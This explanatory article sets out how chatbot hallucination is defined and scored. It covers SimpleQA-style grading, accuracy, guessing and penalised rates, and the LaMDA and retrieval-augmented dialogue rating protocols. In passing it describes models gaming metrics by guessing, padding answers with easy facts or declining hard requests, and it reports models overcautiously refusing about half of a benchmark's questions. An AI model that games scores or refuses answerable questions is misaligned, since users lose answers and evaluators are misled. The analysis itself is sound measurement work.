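# Hallucination in dialogue and open-domain question answering: how human raters measure it and how rates vary with model size

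## What counts as a hallucination in a chatbot's answer

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. A chatbot hallucinates when it names the wrong winner of a Nobel Prize or cites a research paper nobody wrote. Such statements tend to be as fluent as true ones, so readers who do not already know the answer cannot identify them from the wording. The term comes from psychology, where it means a perception that feels real but has no external cause. Ji, Lee and colleagues recount in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) that computer vision researchers first used the term favourably, for methods that fill in missing detail in an image.

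A language model is a program that predicts what text comes next. Researchers usually measure its size by its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, and there are often many billions of them. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text and picks up both facts and falsehoods. In post-training, its developers shape it into an assistant, using example conversations and ratings of its answers. Researchers call a setting closed-book when the chatbot answers from its parameters alone, without a search engine or documents. A chatbot can also abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. How often it abstains depends partly on post-training. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that grading answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know", teaches models to guess.

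### Factuality and faithfulness

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which a model is given a passage that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London". A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Researchers who study summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage. But it might be considered correct in open-domain question answering, where people ask factual questions on any subject without supplying a passage that contains the answer.

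The two researchers are checking different properties. Factuality is whether a statement agrees with the world, which a checker establishes from reliable sources. Faithfulness is whether a statement agrees with a text the model received. The reply about Holmes is factual but unfaithful. A summary can also be faithful but not factual if it repeats a mistake from the article it summarizes.

A second distinction comes from early work on summaries. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) separated intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material the source does not contain. Ji and colleagues define intrinsic hallucinations as contradicting the source and extrinsic ones as neither supported nor contradicted by it. In one of their examples of an intrinsic hallucination, an article dates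 the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021. In an extrinsic example, an article about COVID-19 vaccines mentions that clinical trials have begun, and the summary adds that China has started some, which the article neither confirms nor denies.

A closed-book answer has no supplied source, so the distinction has to be adapted. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) divides factual errors into contradictions of real-world facts and fabrications, which include claims that no available source can verify. A checker can cite evidence against a contradiction but may have only a failed search to show for a fabrication.

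### Three choices behind every definition

In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) review 64 human evaluations of hallucination and describe three ways in which definitions differ. First, the checker may compare a statement with the supplied text, outside knowledge, or the model's own other statements. Second, some definitions require a contradiction, while others count any statement that nothing confirms. Third, raters may give a single yes or no, or choose from a long list of error types. The scheme in *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) divides faithfulness errors alone into three types, depending on whether the answer departs from the user's instruction, the context or its own logic.

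Researchers are often vague about the standard of proof. One definition quoted by Schmidtová and colleagues gives the clean score to answers with "no stuff that is not factual" and the other score to gibberish or any answer with even one incorrect item. Raters using this definition can't tell how to score a claim that nobody can confirm or refute. Schmidtová and colleagues recommend that researchers spell out all three choices, add concrete examples and test the definition with annotators before using it.

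Liu and colleagues turn these choices into a formula. The designer of a test specifies a reference world *W* (a document, a database, the real world), the part of it that the model can see, and a policy *P* for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim *c* in the answer to a question *x* then receives one of three values, true, false or unknown, which they write *T*(*x*, *c*). The answer *y* contains a hallucination if and only if

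*T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim *c* in *y*.

The reply in the Holmes puzzle is therefore a hallucination under the policy where the passage takes precedence over everything else, but not under the one where the real world does.

Definitions of hallucination differ on whether to count claims that are unverifiable rather than false. Liu and colleagues imagine a question about Freedonia, a country invented for a Marx Brothers film. The model has an article stating that Freedonia is fictional and has no capital, yet it answers that the capital is Freedstadt and that two million people live there. Liu and colleagues mark the capital false and the population "unknown", which does not count as false. Under a definition that includes unverifiable fabrication, the population figure would also be a hallucination, so two careful raters using different definitions would return different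 counts for the same answer.

Liu and colleagues also want to limit "hallucination" to errors in how the model represents the world. They exclude cases in which a model may register its own uncertainty but answers confidently because training rewarded confidence. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with their formula, which counts any false claim as a hallucination, whatever its cause. A rater who sees only the answer also cannot tell whether a false claim came from such an error or from a guess.

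### HalluLens: a proposal to separate hallucination from factuality

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating hallucination from factuality. It defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input, and factuality as correctness judged by an outside authority. Under these definitions, a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data has made a factual error but has not hallucinated.

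They reason partly that facts about the world change and are sometimes disputed, whereas a model's training data give a reference point tied to the model itself. They also point out that hallucination and poor factuality have different remedies. Refusing to answer when uncertain will reduce a model's hallucinations without adding to its knowledge, while retrieved documents can improve its factuality by adding knowledge.

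This definition is hard to test because outsiders can rarely inspect a model's full training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models trained on it. They also ask about things that do not exist, such as made-up animal species, where the model should abstain. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, adopt much the same definition but object to the stand-in. A long answer may draw on another training document, so contradicting a Wikipedia article does not prove that it contradicts the training data. They instead make the model cite its sources, and an automatic checker looks up each source and tests whether it supports the claim. This procedure is sensible, but it is close to ordinary fact-checking and has only a weak link to the training data.

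The dispute over definitions may not matter much for short questions with stable answers, but the definitions diverge on less straightforward material. Bang and colleagues compared their Wikipedia questions with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI presents as a test of factuality, and found that models ranked similarly on both. This is unsurprising, since about 80% of SimpleQA's questions come from Wikipedia.

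### Hard cases

The table applies three definitions to six kinds of statement. The faithfulness column uses the wide standard, which counts any unsupported statement as a hallucination.

| Statement | Unfaithful to a supplied text? | Factual error? | Hallucination for Bang and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claim missing from the supplied source | Yes | No | Yes, where the task is to follow the source |
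| Outdated fact | Only if a supplied text fails to support it | Yes | No, if it matches the training data |
| Wrong answer with a hedge | Depends on the rule for hedges | Depends on the rule for hedges | Yes, under their grading instructions |
| Common misconception | Only if a supplied text fails to support it | Yes | No, if the training data contain it |
| Opinion | Yes, if the model adds it to a summary | No | No, if the training data offer support for it |
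| "I baked three cakes last week" | Depends on the character description and earlier turns | Nothing to check | Unclear |

Maynez and colleagues found the first case in summaries of a news article about the race for London mayor. The article never mentions the year of the election, but one model's summary correctly added "2016", as did the journalist's original summary. They call this a factual hallucination and find it acceptable where it makes for a better summary. In summaries of 500 BBC articles, however, more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Little can be inferred from that share about today's rates, because the summarisation models of 2020 were far weaker than current chatbots.

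If asked which city hosted the latest Summer Olympics, a model whose training data end in 2023 will probably name Tokyo. This answer is outdated but consistent with the model's training data. Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination, and Fan and colleagues also treat stale training data as a separate kind of failure.

TruthfulQA is a 2022 test made up of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Many researchers use it to measure hallucination, but Bang and colleagues say that it measures factuality. Factuality labels depend on the quality of the reference answers. Bang and colleagues counted more than 200 responses, about a quarter of the test, that the usual multiple-choice scoring marks wrong but that could be factually correct. Asked who said "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar", one model replied that people often attribute the line to Freud but that no solid evidence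 shows he said it. The official answer is that nobody knows who said it, and the model lost the point.

Hedged answers probably distort comparisons between chatbots more than anything else. If a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, a model might answer, "I'm not certain, but I believe it was Haruki Murakami," when the winner was Jon Fosse. Under the annotation rules of *HalluScore* (2026), a cautious answer is not a hallucination. Liu and colleagues hold that "X is likely true" and "X is true" are different claims, and they would evaluate the hedged one only if it is specific enough to be falsifiable, for example "70% likely". *HalluLens* classes a reply as an abstention if the model says it lacks the information, but classes any answer it offers as an attempt, so the guess about Murakami would count as a hallucination. A model that hedges by habit could therefore score much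 better under one rule than under another.

Chatbots often mix opinions with factual claims. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a chatbot says that it likes the tennis player Novak Djokovic and then that he has been among the world's top ten. A rater can check only the second claim. Some questions make fact and opinion harder to separate. TruthfulQA includes a question about which countries in the European Union have "big" oil reserves, and the right answer depends on what the reader takes "big" to mean. Bang and colleagues do not count a controversial statement as a hallucination if the training data contain evidence for it.

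The remark about cakes is literally false when it comes from a program, but no rater can look it up, and evaluators of dialogue commonly exclude claims about private or imaginary people. Excluded remarks don't affect groundedness, which is the share of responses supported by a reliable source, among those that make claims about the world. If the designers gave the chatbot a character description, such as "I am a high school teacher", raters can at least check whether the remark is consistent with it. The exclusion makes sense for role-play, but less so when a user sincerely asks whether the chatbot has tried a recipe.

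### What a conversation adds

Much of an ordinary conversation contains no factual claims to check. A rater therefore has to decide whether a turn makes a claim about the world, which "That sounds fun" does not, before judging whether it is true. Ji and colleagues observe that researchers tolerate more hallucination in small talk than in summaries, because designers want a small-talk chatbot to be engaging as well as faithful.

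Other turns do make claims, but those claims depend on earlier turns. Nobody can verify "He was 33" without the turn that establishes who he was and what he was doing at the time. The conversation is also a source that a reply can contradict. Ji and colleagues count such a contradiction as an intrinsic hallucination, and they describe systems that give one name when a user asks "What is your name?" and another when the user asks "May I ask your name?".

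Errors can also carry over from one turn to the next, because the model's earlier answers are part of the input for each new reply. Fan and colleagues tested this by having a second language model play the user and ask two follow-up questions after each opening question. On the topics that required citations (law, research and medicine), hallucination rates rose over the three turns, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later. In programming, hallucination rates fell. Fan and colleagues attribute this to requests becoming narrower, from "build X" to "fix this function", which gives the model less opportunity to make things up.

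*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports a much higher figure, tracing 70–90% of errors in multi-turn tasks to the model's previous responses. The two results are compatible because Fan and colleagues measured how many early mistakes came back, whereas the higher figure is the share of errors that originated in earlier responses. It also includes reasoning errors, such as arithmetic slips, as well as false statements of fact.

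Faithfulness and factuality conflict when a chatbot has made an error earlier in the conversation. If it repeats a false citation from its first turn in its third, it is consistent with the conversation but wrong about the world. Correcting the citation would contradict the first turn, so the correction would be an intrinsic hallucination under a literal reading of Ji and colleagues' definition, even though the user would be better informed. Raters of dialogue need an explicit exception for honest corrections and a rule for whether to count a repeated mistake once or every time it appears.

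## How a hallucination rate is calculated

Short factual questions avoid most of the difficulties of rating dialogue. "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" has one answer, Michio Sugeno, and a grader only has to compare the model's reply with it. Researchers label each reply, count the labels and divide one count by another. They differ in which counts they use, and this choice can reverse the ranking of two models.

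### Marking an answer against a reference

The question about the award comes from SimpleQA, the OpenAI test that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). A ChatGPT model gives each answer one of three labels. An answer is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and does not contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference in any way, even with a hedge. It is not attempted if it leaves out some or all of the reference answer without contradicting it. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect because only Weghorst scored that way, while advice to look it up online counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 of the model's labels, 100 of each kind, and disagreed with two.

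AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, adds a fourth label for partly correct answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The boundary between correct and partly correct is not entirely clear, because the grading model is instructed to accept "100.2 million" as correct when the reference is 100 million, but to rate "28.1 million" as only partly correct when the reference is 28.

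Graders also need a rule for replies that list several candidates. The original SimpleQA instructions give the example of a reply that Barack Obama's daughters are Malia and Sasha, or perhaps Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia, and class it as incorrect. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) classes nearly the same reply as not attempted, because the model never commits to one candidate. If the model does commit, the grader marks the candidate it chose. A model that often lists candidates will therefore have a lower error rate under the newer rule, although its answers are no better.

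### How the questions and reference answers are made

OpenAI's paid annotators wrote SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time, and the writer had to link to a page supporting that answer. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed and their sources came from at least two different websites.

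As a final check, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions and matched the reference on 94.4%. Wei and colleagues checked the 56 mismatches by hand. The automatic grader had wrongly rejected 15 answers, and the third annotator had made mistakes on another 13. The other 28 mismatches came from faults in the questions or references. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition in two different years. Wei and colleagues therefore estimated that about 3% of the items were faulty. Even a perfect model would lose some marks on such a test, so a failure to match the reference does not prove that the model hallucinated. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the same point about tests that require an exact match, because the list of accepted wordings may omit a valid answer.

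Haas and colleagues, who work at Google, found more to fix. SimpleQA had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, which they suspect came from a single annotator. They cut the set in stages:

- 3,095 questions remained after they allowed only one question per source page, and 2,664 after they removed near-duplicates.
- 1,855 remained after they dropped questions whose sources restrict the use of their pages by AI developers.
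- 1,218 remained after they balanced topics and answer types.
- 1,073 remained after they removed questions with ambiguous answers or conflicting sources, and 1,000 after they discarded questions that the leading models all answered correctly.

They also gave numerical answers an accepted range. The reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282, and the grader now accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. This change alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions, so small differences between models on the original test may partly reflect how strictly the grader marks numerical answers.

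Artificial Analysis automated most of this work. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 used authoritative publications to write 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. It then revised or removed the poor ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It removed a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. This is much cheaper than hiring annotators, though Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may favour models of the same family.

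The current version, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had already published and those that had become too easy. It also corrected faulty questions and added new ones. Most models score lower on this version because the questions are harder, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

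All of these tests select hard questions. SimpleQA's writers could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) starts from facts that many users look up, but it also keeps only questions that are hard for models. A 40% error rate on such a test does not mean that 40% of a chatbot's everyday answers are wrong.

### Four rates from the same counts

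Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* partly correct, *i* incorrect and *a* not attempted, so the number of questions is *N* = *c* + *p* + *i* + *a*. Researchers compute four main rates from these counts. Suppose a large and a small model are each asked the same 100 questions. The large model answers 60 correctly and 30 incorrectly, and does not attempt 10. The small model answers 20 correctly and 32 incorrectly, and does not attempt 48. Neither gives a partly correct answer.

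| Rate | Formula | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* / *N* | 60% | 20% |
| Overall error rate | *i* / *N* | 30% | 32% |
| Error rate among attempts | *i* / (*c* + *p* + *i*) | 33% | 62% |
| Guessing rate | *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*) | 75% | 40% |

The overall error rates are almost equal. Among the questions each model tried to answer, the small model was wrong nearly twice as often as the large one. But the guessing rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and by that measure the large model does worse. It gave a wrong answer to 30 of 40 such questions, while the small model gave a wrong answer to 32 of 80.

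The guessing rate and accuracy together determine the overall error rate. The number of questions not answered correctly is *N* − *c*, so

*i* / *N* = [*i* / (*N* − *c*)] × [(*N* − *c*) / *N*],

or, in words,

overall error rate = guessing rate × (1 − accuracy).

For the large model this is 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30, and for the small one it is 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32. The large model lacked the answer half as often, but when it did, it gave a wrong answer nearly twice as often, so the two differences almost cancelled. Comparing only the overall error rates would suggest that size made hardly any difference.

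Real models can differ even more. In Wei and colleagues' results, Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in its family, got 5.1% of SimpleQA right and 19.6% wrong. Claude 3 Opus, the largest, got 23.5% right and 36.9% wrong. Opus gave almost twice as many wrong answers, and its guessing rate was 48%, compared with 21% for Haiku. But when Opus attempted an answer, it was wrong 61% of the time, compared with 79% for Haiku. Someone could use this pair as evidence that larger models hallucinate more or that they hallucinate less, depending on which rate they cite.

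Models with similar error rates among attempts can also have very different overall error rates. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were each wrong on about 46% of the questions they attempted, but GPT-5 attempted 94.6% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 only 35.5%. Haas and colleagues report accuracies of 50.9% and 19.2%, which imply overall error rates of about 44% and 16%, and guessing rates of about 89% and 20%.

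"Guessing rate" is a convenient but inexact name, because a wrong answer may come from a misconception the model learned in training rather than from a guess. The numerator also leaves out lucky guesses, which the grader counts as correct. The rate becomes unstable as accuracy rises. For example, a model with 98 correct answers, two wrong ones and no abstentions has a guessing rate of 100%, although its overall error rate is 2%.

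### What researchers call the "hallucination rate"

Researchers use "hallucination rate" for several of these quantities. Jackson and colleagues use it for the guessing rate, and *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants, does the same. It searches replies for phrases such as "not found" to determine whether the model declined.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) uses "hallucination rate" to mean the overall error rate. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both matched its reference descriptions 38.8% of the time, but Llama's hallucination rate was 30.0% and Gemma's was 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often. Because accuracy was equal, the whole difference under the identity comes from guessing, at rates of about 49% for Llama and 96% for Gemma.

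*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts any answer the model gives when it should have abstained as a hallucination. In one of its tests, the model received no supporting evidence for any of the 100 questions and had to abstain on all of them, so even a true answer counted as a hallucination. Figures from these papers should not be ranked together unless someone has recalculated them from the underlying counts.

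### Counting questions, responses or claims

A short answer usually states one fact, so counting wrong answers gives about the same rate as counting wrong statements. The choice matters much more for longer answers. Suppose a user asks when a novelist was born, and the model gives the right date and nine other facts, one of them false. A grader counting per question checks only the date and finds no error. A grader counting per response records a hallucination because the reply contains a false statement. A grader counting per claim finds that one claim in ten is false.

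Answer length affects the per-response rate most directly. If each claim has a probability *e* of being false, independently of the others, then a response with *n* claims contains at least one falsehood with probability

1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *e* at 2%, this is 2% for a single claim, 18% for ten claims and 64% for fifty. Two models with the same *e* could have very different per-response rates just because one writes longer responses. The calculation simplifies by assuming that errors are independent. A model that confuses two people of the same name will make many false claims in one response, and this clustering lowers the per-response rate for a given *e*. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) fits long answers into its theory by treating any response with a falsehood as an error, but notes that it would be natural to consider the number of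 errors.

The per-claim rate does not automatically rise with length, but a model can lower it by adding easy facts. If one claim in five is false, the rate is 20%. Adding fifteen true claims lowers it to 5%, although the false claim is still there. Researchers must also decide how to combine responses. If one response has one false claim out of two and another has none out of eighteen, the pooled rate is 5%, but the average of the two responses' rates is 25%. Refusals contain no claims, so a model can also lower its per-claim rate by declining difficult requests, as it can with the error rate among attempts.

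When hallucinations are counted per question, the length of an answer barely affects the rate, but only because the grader ignores everything beyond the requested fact. Haas and colleagues give the example of a question about who was governor of Assam from February to May 1949. One model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he served until May 1950, a year longer than the question implied. Under their revised instructions, the grader checks only the name, so the extra date cannot affect the mark even if it is wrong.

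### Which rate to use

Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the error rate among attempts. In the 100-question example, that person has more reason to trust the large model, despite its higher guessing rate. The overall error rate is more useful to an organisation that sends every question to a chatbot and publishes whatever comes back, because it predicts how many false answers the organisation will publish per hundred questions.

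The guessing rate is more useful to a developer who plans to give the model a search engine. A model that can detect gaps in its knowledge can search when it needs to, even if it can recall little on its own. Jackson and colleagues make this case for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had an accuracy of only 16% but a guessing rate of 26%. Accuracy measures how much a model can recall. It also shows whether a model's overall error rate is low because it answers correctly or because it declines to answer.

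A lawyer who must withdraw a long filing if it cites one invented case needs the per-response rate. An editor who will check every sentence of a long document anyway probably cares more about the number of false claims in it, which is the per-claim rate multiplied by the number of claims it contains.

These test rates don't apply directly to a user's own questions. Running the model on a sample of those questions and counting the four labels again would give a fairer estimate.

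### Should wrong answers lose points?

Developers like a single score and usually choose accuracy, which rewards guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of its models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on the rest. o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

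Wei and colleagues proposed the F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempts that are correct. When there are no partly correct answers, it works out at

*F* = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *a*).

*Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) still uses a version of it. Wei and colleagues themselves point out that a model can raise its score by guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure, but the threshold is often much lower. Replacing an abstention with an answer that has probability *q* of being right adds, on average, 2*q* to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom. This raises the score if *q* is greater than *F*/2, so a model with an F-score of 30% gains from guesses that are only 16% likely to be right.

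Subtracting points for wrong answers gives the test designer control over this threshold. AA-Omniscience's net score is

100(*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*),

which runs from −100 to 100. The large model in the example scores 30 and the small one −12. More generally, suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. A model that has probability *q* of being right expects *q* − *L*(1 − *q*) from answering, so it should answer only if

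*q* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

The net score has a penalty of *L* = 1 and a threshold of 50%. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. Some exams have long penalized wrong answers too, including older versions of the American SAT.

The best argument for penalizing wrong answers is that developers use scores to choose between models and between training methods. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tests this argument on SimpleQA with a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The safeguard reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer choosing by accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52. It also lowered accuracy and raised the penalized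 score for the three other models tested, from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

The main difficulty is choosing the penalty, because some errors do more harm than others. Inventing the meaning of an acronym is usually less harmful than misstating how many people a lift can carry, and no single *L* suits both. With *L* = 2, the large model in the example would score zero, the same as a model that never answers. With *L* = 4, the penalty in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), it would score well below zero. On AA-Omniscience, a model that always abstained would have come fourth out of 36 at launch. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point, which would lower the threshold to 33%. A model that never answered would still score zero, but one that answered everything and got half right would score 25 instead of zero.

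*KGHaluBench* found that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of its questions, and warned that such overcaution severely limits their usefulness. Penalties for wrong answers also magnify the effect of mistakes in the reference answers. If a grader wrongly rejects a correct answer, the model loses 1 point under accuracy but 1 + *L* points under a penalty of *L*. If *L* = 9 and 3% of items are faulty, as estimated for SimpleQA, a model that answered every question correctly could score as low as 70 out of 100.

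Whether the model is told the scoring rule also matters. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* does not tell the systems about its penalty, in order to measure how they behave as sold. Kalai and colleagues prefer to state the rule in each question, since a model otherwise has no way to determine how cautious to be. With the rule stated, the safeguard improved scores at every penalty they tried, including zero. But they concede that users rarely specify how confident an answer should be, so a test without a stated rule is closer to ordinary use. AA-Omniscience tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, but not how much better.

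Penalising wrong answers is useful, but a single penalised score is less informative than the counts behind it. A net score of zero could mean that a model never answered, or that it got half the questions right and half wrong. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Argon the lowest guessing rate (4%) and Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score (54). The company's broader intelligence index now counts accuracy and the guessing rate separately and gives accuracy twice the weight. Under this weighting, a model that always abstained would still receive the full third of the marks reserved for not guessing. If developers published all four counts, readers could choose a penalty to suit their own use.

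## How people rate a chatbot's turn in a dialogue

A turn in a conversation has no reference answer, so a rater has to decide whether it makes a claim about the world, look for evidence and judge whether the claim is true. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that shows why raters need to look for evidence even when they read carefully. A user asked LaMDA, a Google chatbot, what it thought of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. It drafted a reply that praised her later work and said she had inspired Miró. This is unlikely, because Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s, but few readers would question the remark without checking those dates.

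Researchers have written several protocols, or sets of instructions, for rating a chatbot's replies. The protocols differ in which evidence the rater consults and how the rater should treat a claim that nobody can confirm, so the same reply can pass under one protocol and fail under another.

### One question for what is right, another for what is wrong

In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) tested whether a chatbot makes fewer errors if it can retrieve passages from Wikipedia before replying. They used conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of 22,311 chats between crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) in which one partner could consult Wikipedia. A model wrote the next turn of a conversation, and researchers from the same laboratory rated 100 responses.

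The rater saw the conversation so far, the reply that the human partner had written and the Wikipedia text behind it. If the model had retrieved documents, the rater also saw the one that shared the most words with its reply. Two of the questions concerned facts:

- "Does the response contain some knowledgeable, correct information?"
- "Is some of the model output factually incorrect?"

The second question also covered "an admixture of ideas", such as mixing facts about two people. Raters could mark a response "unclear" if they could not tell whether it was knowledgeable or a hallucination. In two further questions, they judged whether the response made sense and whether they found it engaging.

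BART-Large, a model with 400 million parameters, did badly without retrieval. In a chat about the French footballer Thierry Henry, it replied that he was "born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams". Henry was born in 1977. Asked for a favourite Elvis Presley song, it chose "Love Me Do" and dated it to 1999. The raters found some incorrect content in 68.2% of its responses and some correct information in 34.1%. Eight versions of the same model with retrieval had hallucination rates of 7.9% to 21.5%, and 81.4% to 97.7% of their responses were knowledgeable.

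Both questions ask about "some" of the response, so a reply can get a yes to both. Raters marked 97.7% of one retrieving version's responses as knowledgeable and 20.9% as hallucinated. These figures add up to 118.6%, so if they cover the same set of responses, at least 18.6% of the responses contained both correct and incorrect information. A single right-or-wrong label would hide this mixture, either by counting a mostly informative reply as a failure or by ignoring its false part.

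The "unclear" option is sensible, but the hallucination rate then depends on whether undecided replies count in the denominator. If raters find an error in 60 replies, find none in 25 and cannot decide on 15, the rate is 60% with the undecided replies included and 71% without them. Figures such as 68.2% cannot be shares of exactly 100 responses, so either some ratings were excluded or some responses received more than one rating.

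Retrieving more text did not always help. In a version that combined the retrieved documents before writing, the hallucination rate rose from 7.9% with five documents to 19.8% with 25. Smaller differences in these results are less reliable. If each rate is based on about 100 responses, a rate near 20% has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way. The raters also belonged to the laboratory that built the systems, and they would have known which replies came from a model with retrieval because those replies came with a retrieved document. Neither weakness is likely to explain a fall from 68% to 22% or less.

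In the study by Shuster and colleagues, every system that people rated used BART-Large, so the human ratings can't be used to compare model sizes. The researchers compared sizes with an automatic score, Knowledge F1, which measures word overlap between a reply and the Wikipedia text that the human partner had used. With retrieval, the chatbot BlenderBot scored 23.9 at 90 million parameters, 23.2 at 400 million and 20.2 at 3 billion, while T5's score barely changed between 220 and 770 million. The researchers suggest that the largest BlenderBot may have relied on its conversational fluency instead of the retrieved text. Their conclusion that hallucination occurs regardless of model size needs better evidence, because a correct reply about some other fact would also score poorly and all of these models are very small by current standards.

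### LaMDA's raters look for a claim, then for a source

Thoppilan and colleagues also used conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia, but they relied on crowdworkers and gave them a search tool. Each model produced 784 responses, and three people labelled each one. The instructions call the two speakers A and B, with the chatbot as B, and take the rater through three questions:

1. Is the conversation understandable? A rater who answers no says whether it is nonsense or in a language other than English.
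2. "Does B's response contain any factual claims?" A single claim is enough for a yes. Claims about the speaker, the user or people unknown to the public do not count, because nobody can verify them objectively.
3. "Is B's response factually correct?" The rater searches for evidence on every claim and chooses "Yes", "No" or "Not Sure".

Some of the smaller rules affect the results. A rater who is unsure whether a reply contains a claim must answer yes, and any reply with a web link counts as containing one. If the link does not open, the rater must answer no to the third question, even if the sentence beside it is true. A rater should choose "No" for information that is not the general consensus in search results, but "Not Sure" where a consensus is hard to find, so two careful raters could easily give different answers for the same disputed claim.

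The final label is the one that at least two of the three raters chose. Voting protects the result from one careless rater, but the other two can outvote the only rater who found the right source. The third question has three options, so each rater can choose a different one, which leaves no majority.

From these labels come two rates that differ only in the denominator. Let *n* be the number of responses, *w* the number that make claims about the external world, and *s* the number whose claims an authoritative source supports. Then

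groundedness = *s* / *w* and informativeness = *s* / *n*.

It follows that

informativeness = groundedness × (*w* / *n*).

A reply such as "That's a great idea" lowers informativeness but leaves groundedness unchanged, because it adds only to *n*, the total number of replies.

| | Replies with claims | Replies with supported claims | Groundedness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative chatbot | 80 | 60 | 75% | 60% |
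| Cautious chatbot | 20 | 18 | 90% | 18% |

The cautious chatbot is better grounded but gives users far less information. The talkative one gives 20 unsupported replies, compared with two from the cautious one. Someone who saw only one of the two rates would misjudge at least one of the chatbots.

The largest LaMDA model, with search, reached a groundedness of 73.2%. The remaining 26.8% may include replies whose claims were hard to verify or whose links were dead, so it is not a rate of falsehoods. Among replies that made claims other than well-known facts (such as the number of legs on a horse), 65% cited a web address. Thoppilan and colleagues call this share "citation accuracy", but a reply could cite an irrelevant page and still count.

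Raters also scored human-written replies by the same procedure, for comparison. Other crowdworkers wrote these replies to a sample of the same conversations, with instructions to be informative and well grounded. When the writers could search, they scored well above LaMDA on both groundedness and informativeness, but without search they scored below it on informativeness. The comparison may be undemanding, because the writers had little training and no financial incentive to write good replies.

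When collecting conversations for training rather than evaluation, the researchers counted a claim as common knowledge if three crowdworkers all said they knew it to be true. Nobody looked these claims up. This saves a lot of searching for well-known facts, but it is less safe for popular misconceptions, which three people can easily share.

### Checking a reply against one identified source

LaMDA's raters did their own searches, so two people could judge the same reply from different web pages. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by introducing a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources, which fixes the source in advance. As Thoppilan and colleagues describe it, raters first say whether they can understand and identify the information in the turn, and then whether a source supports all of it.

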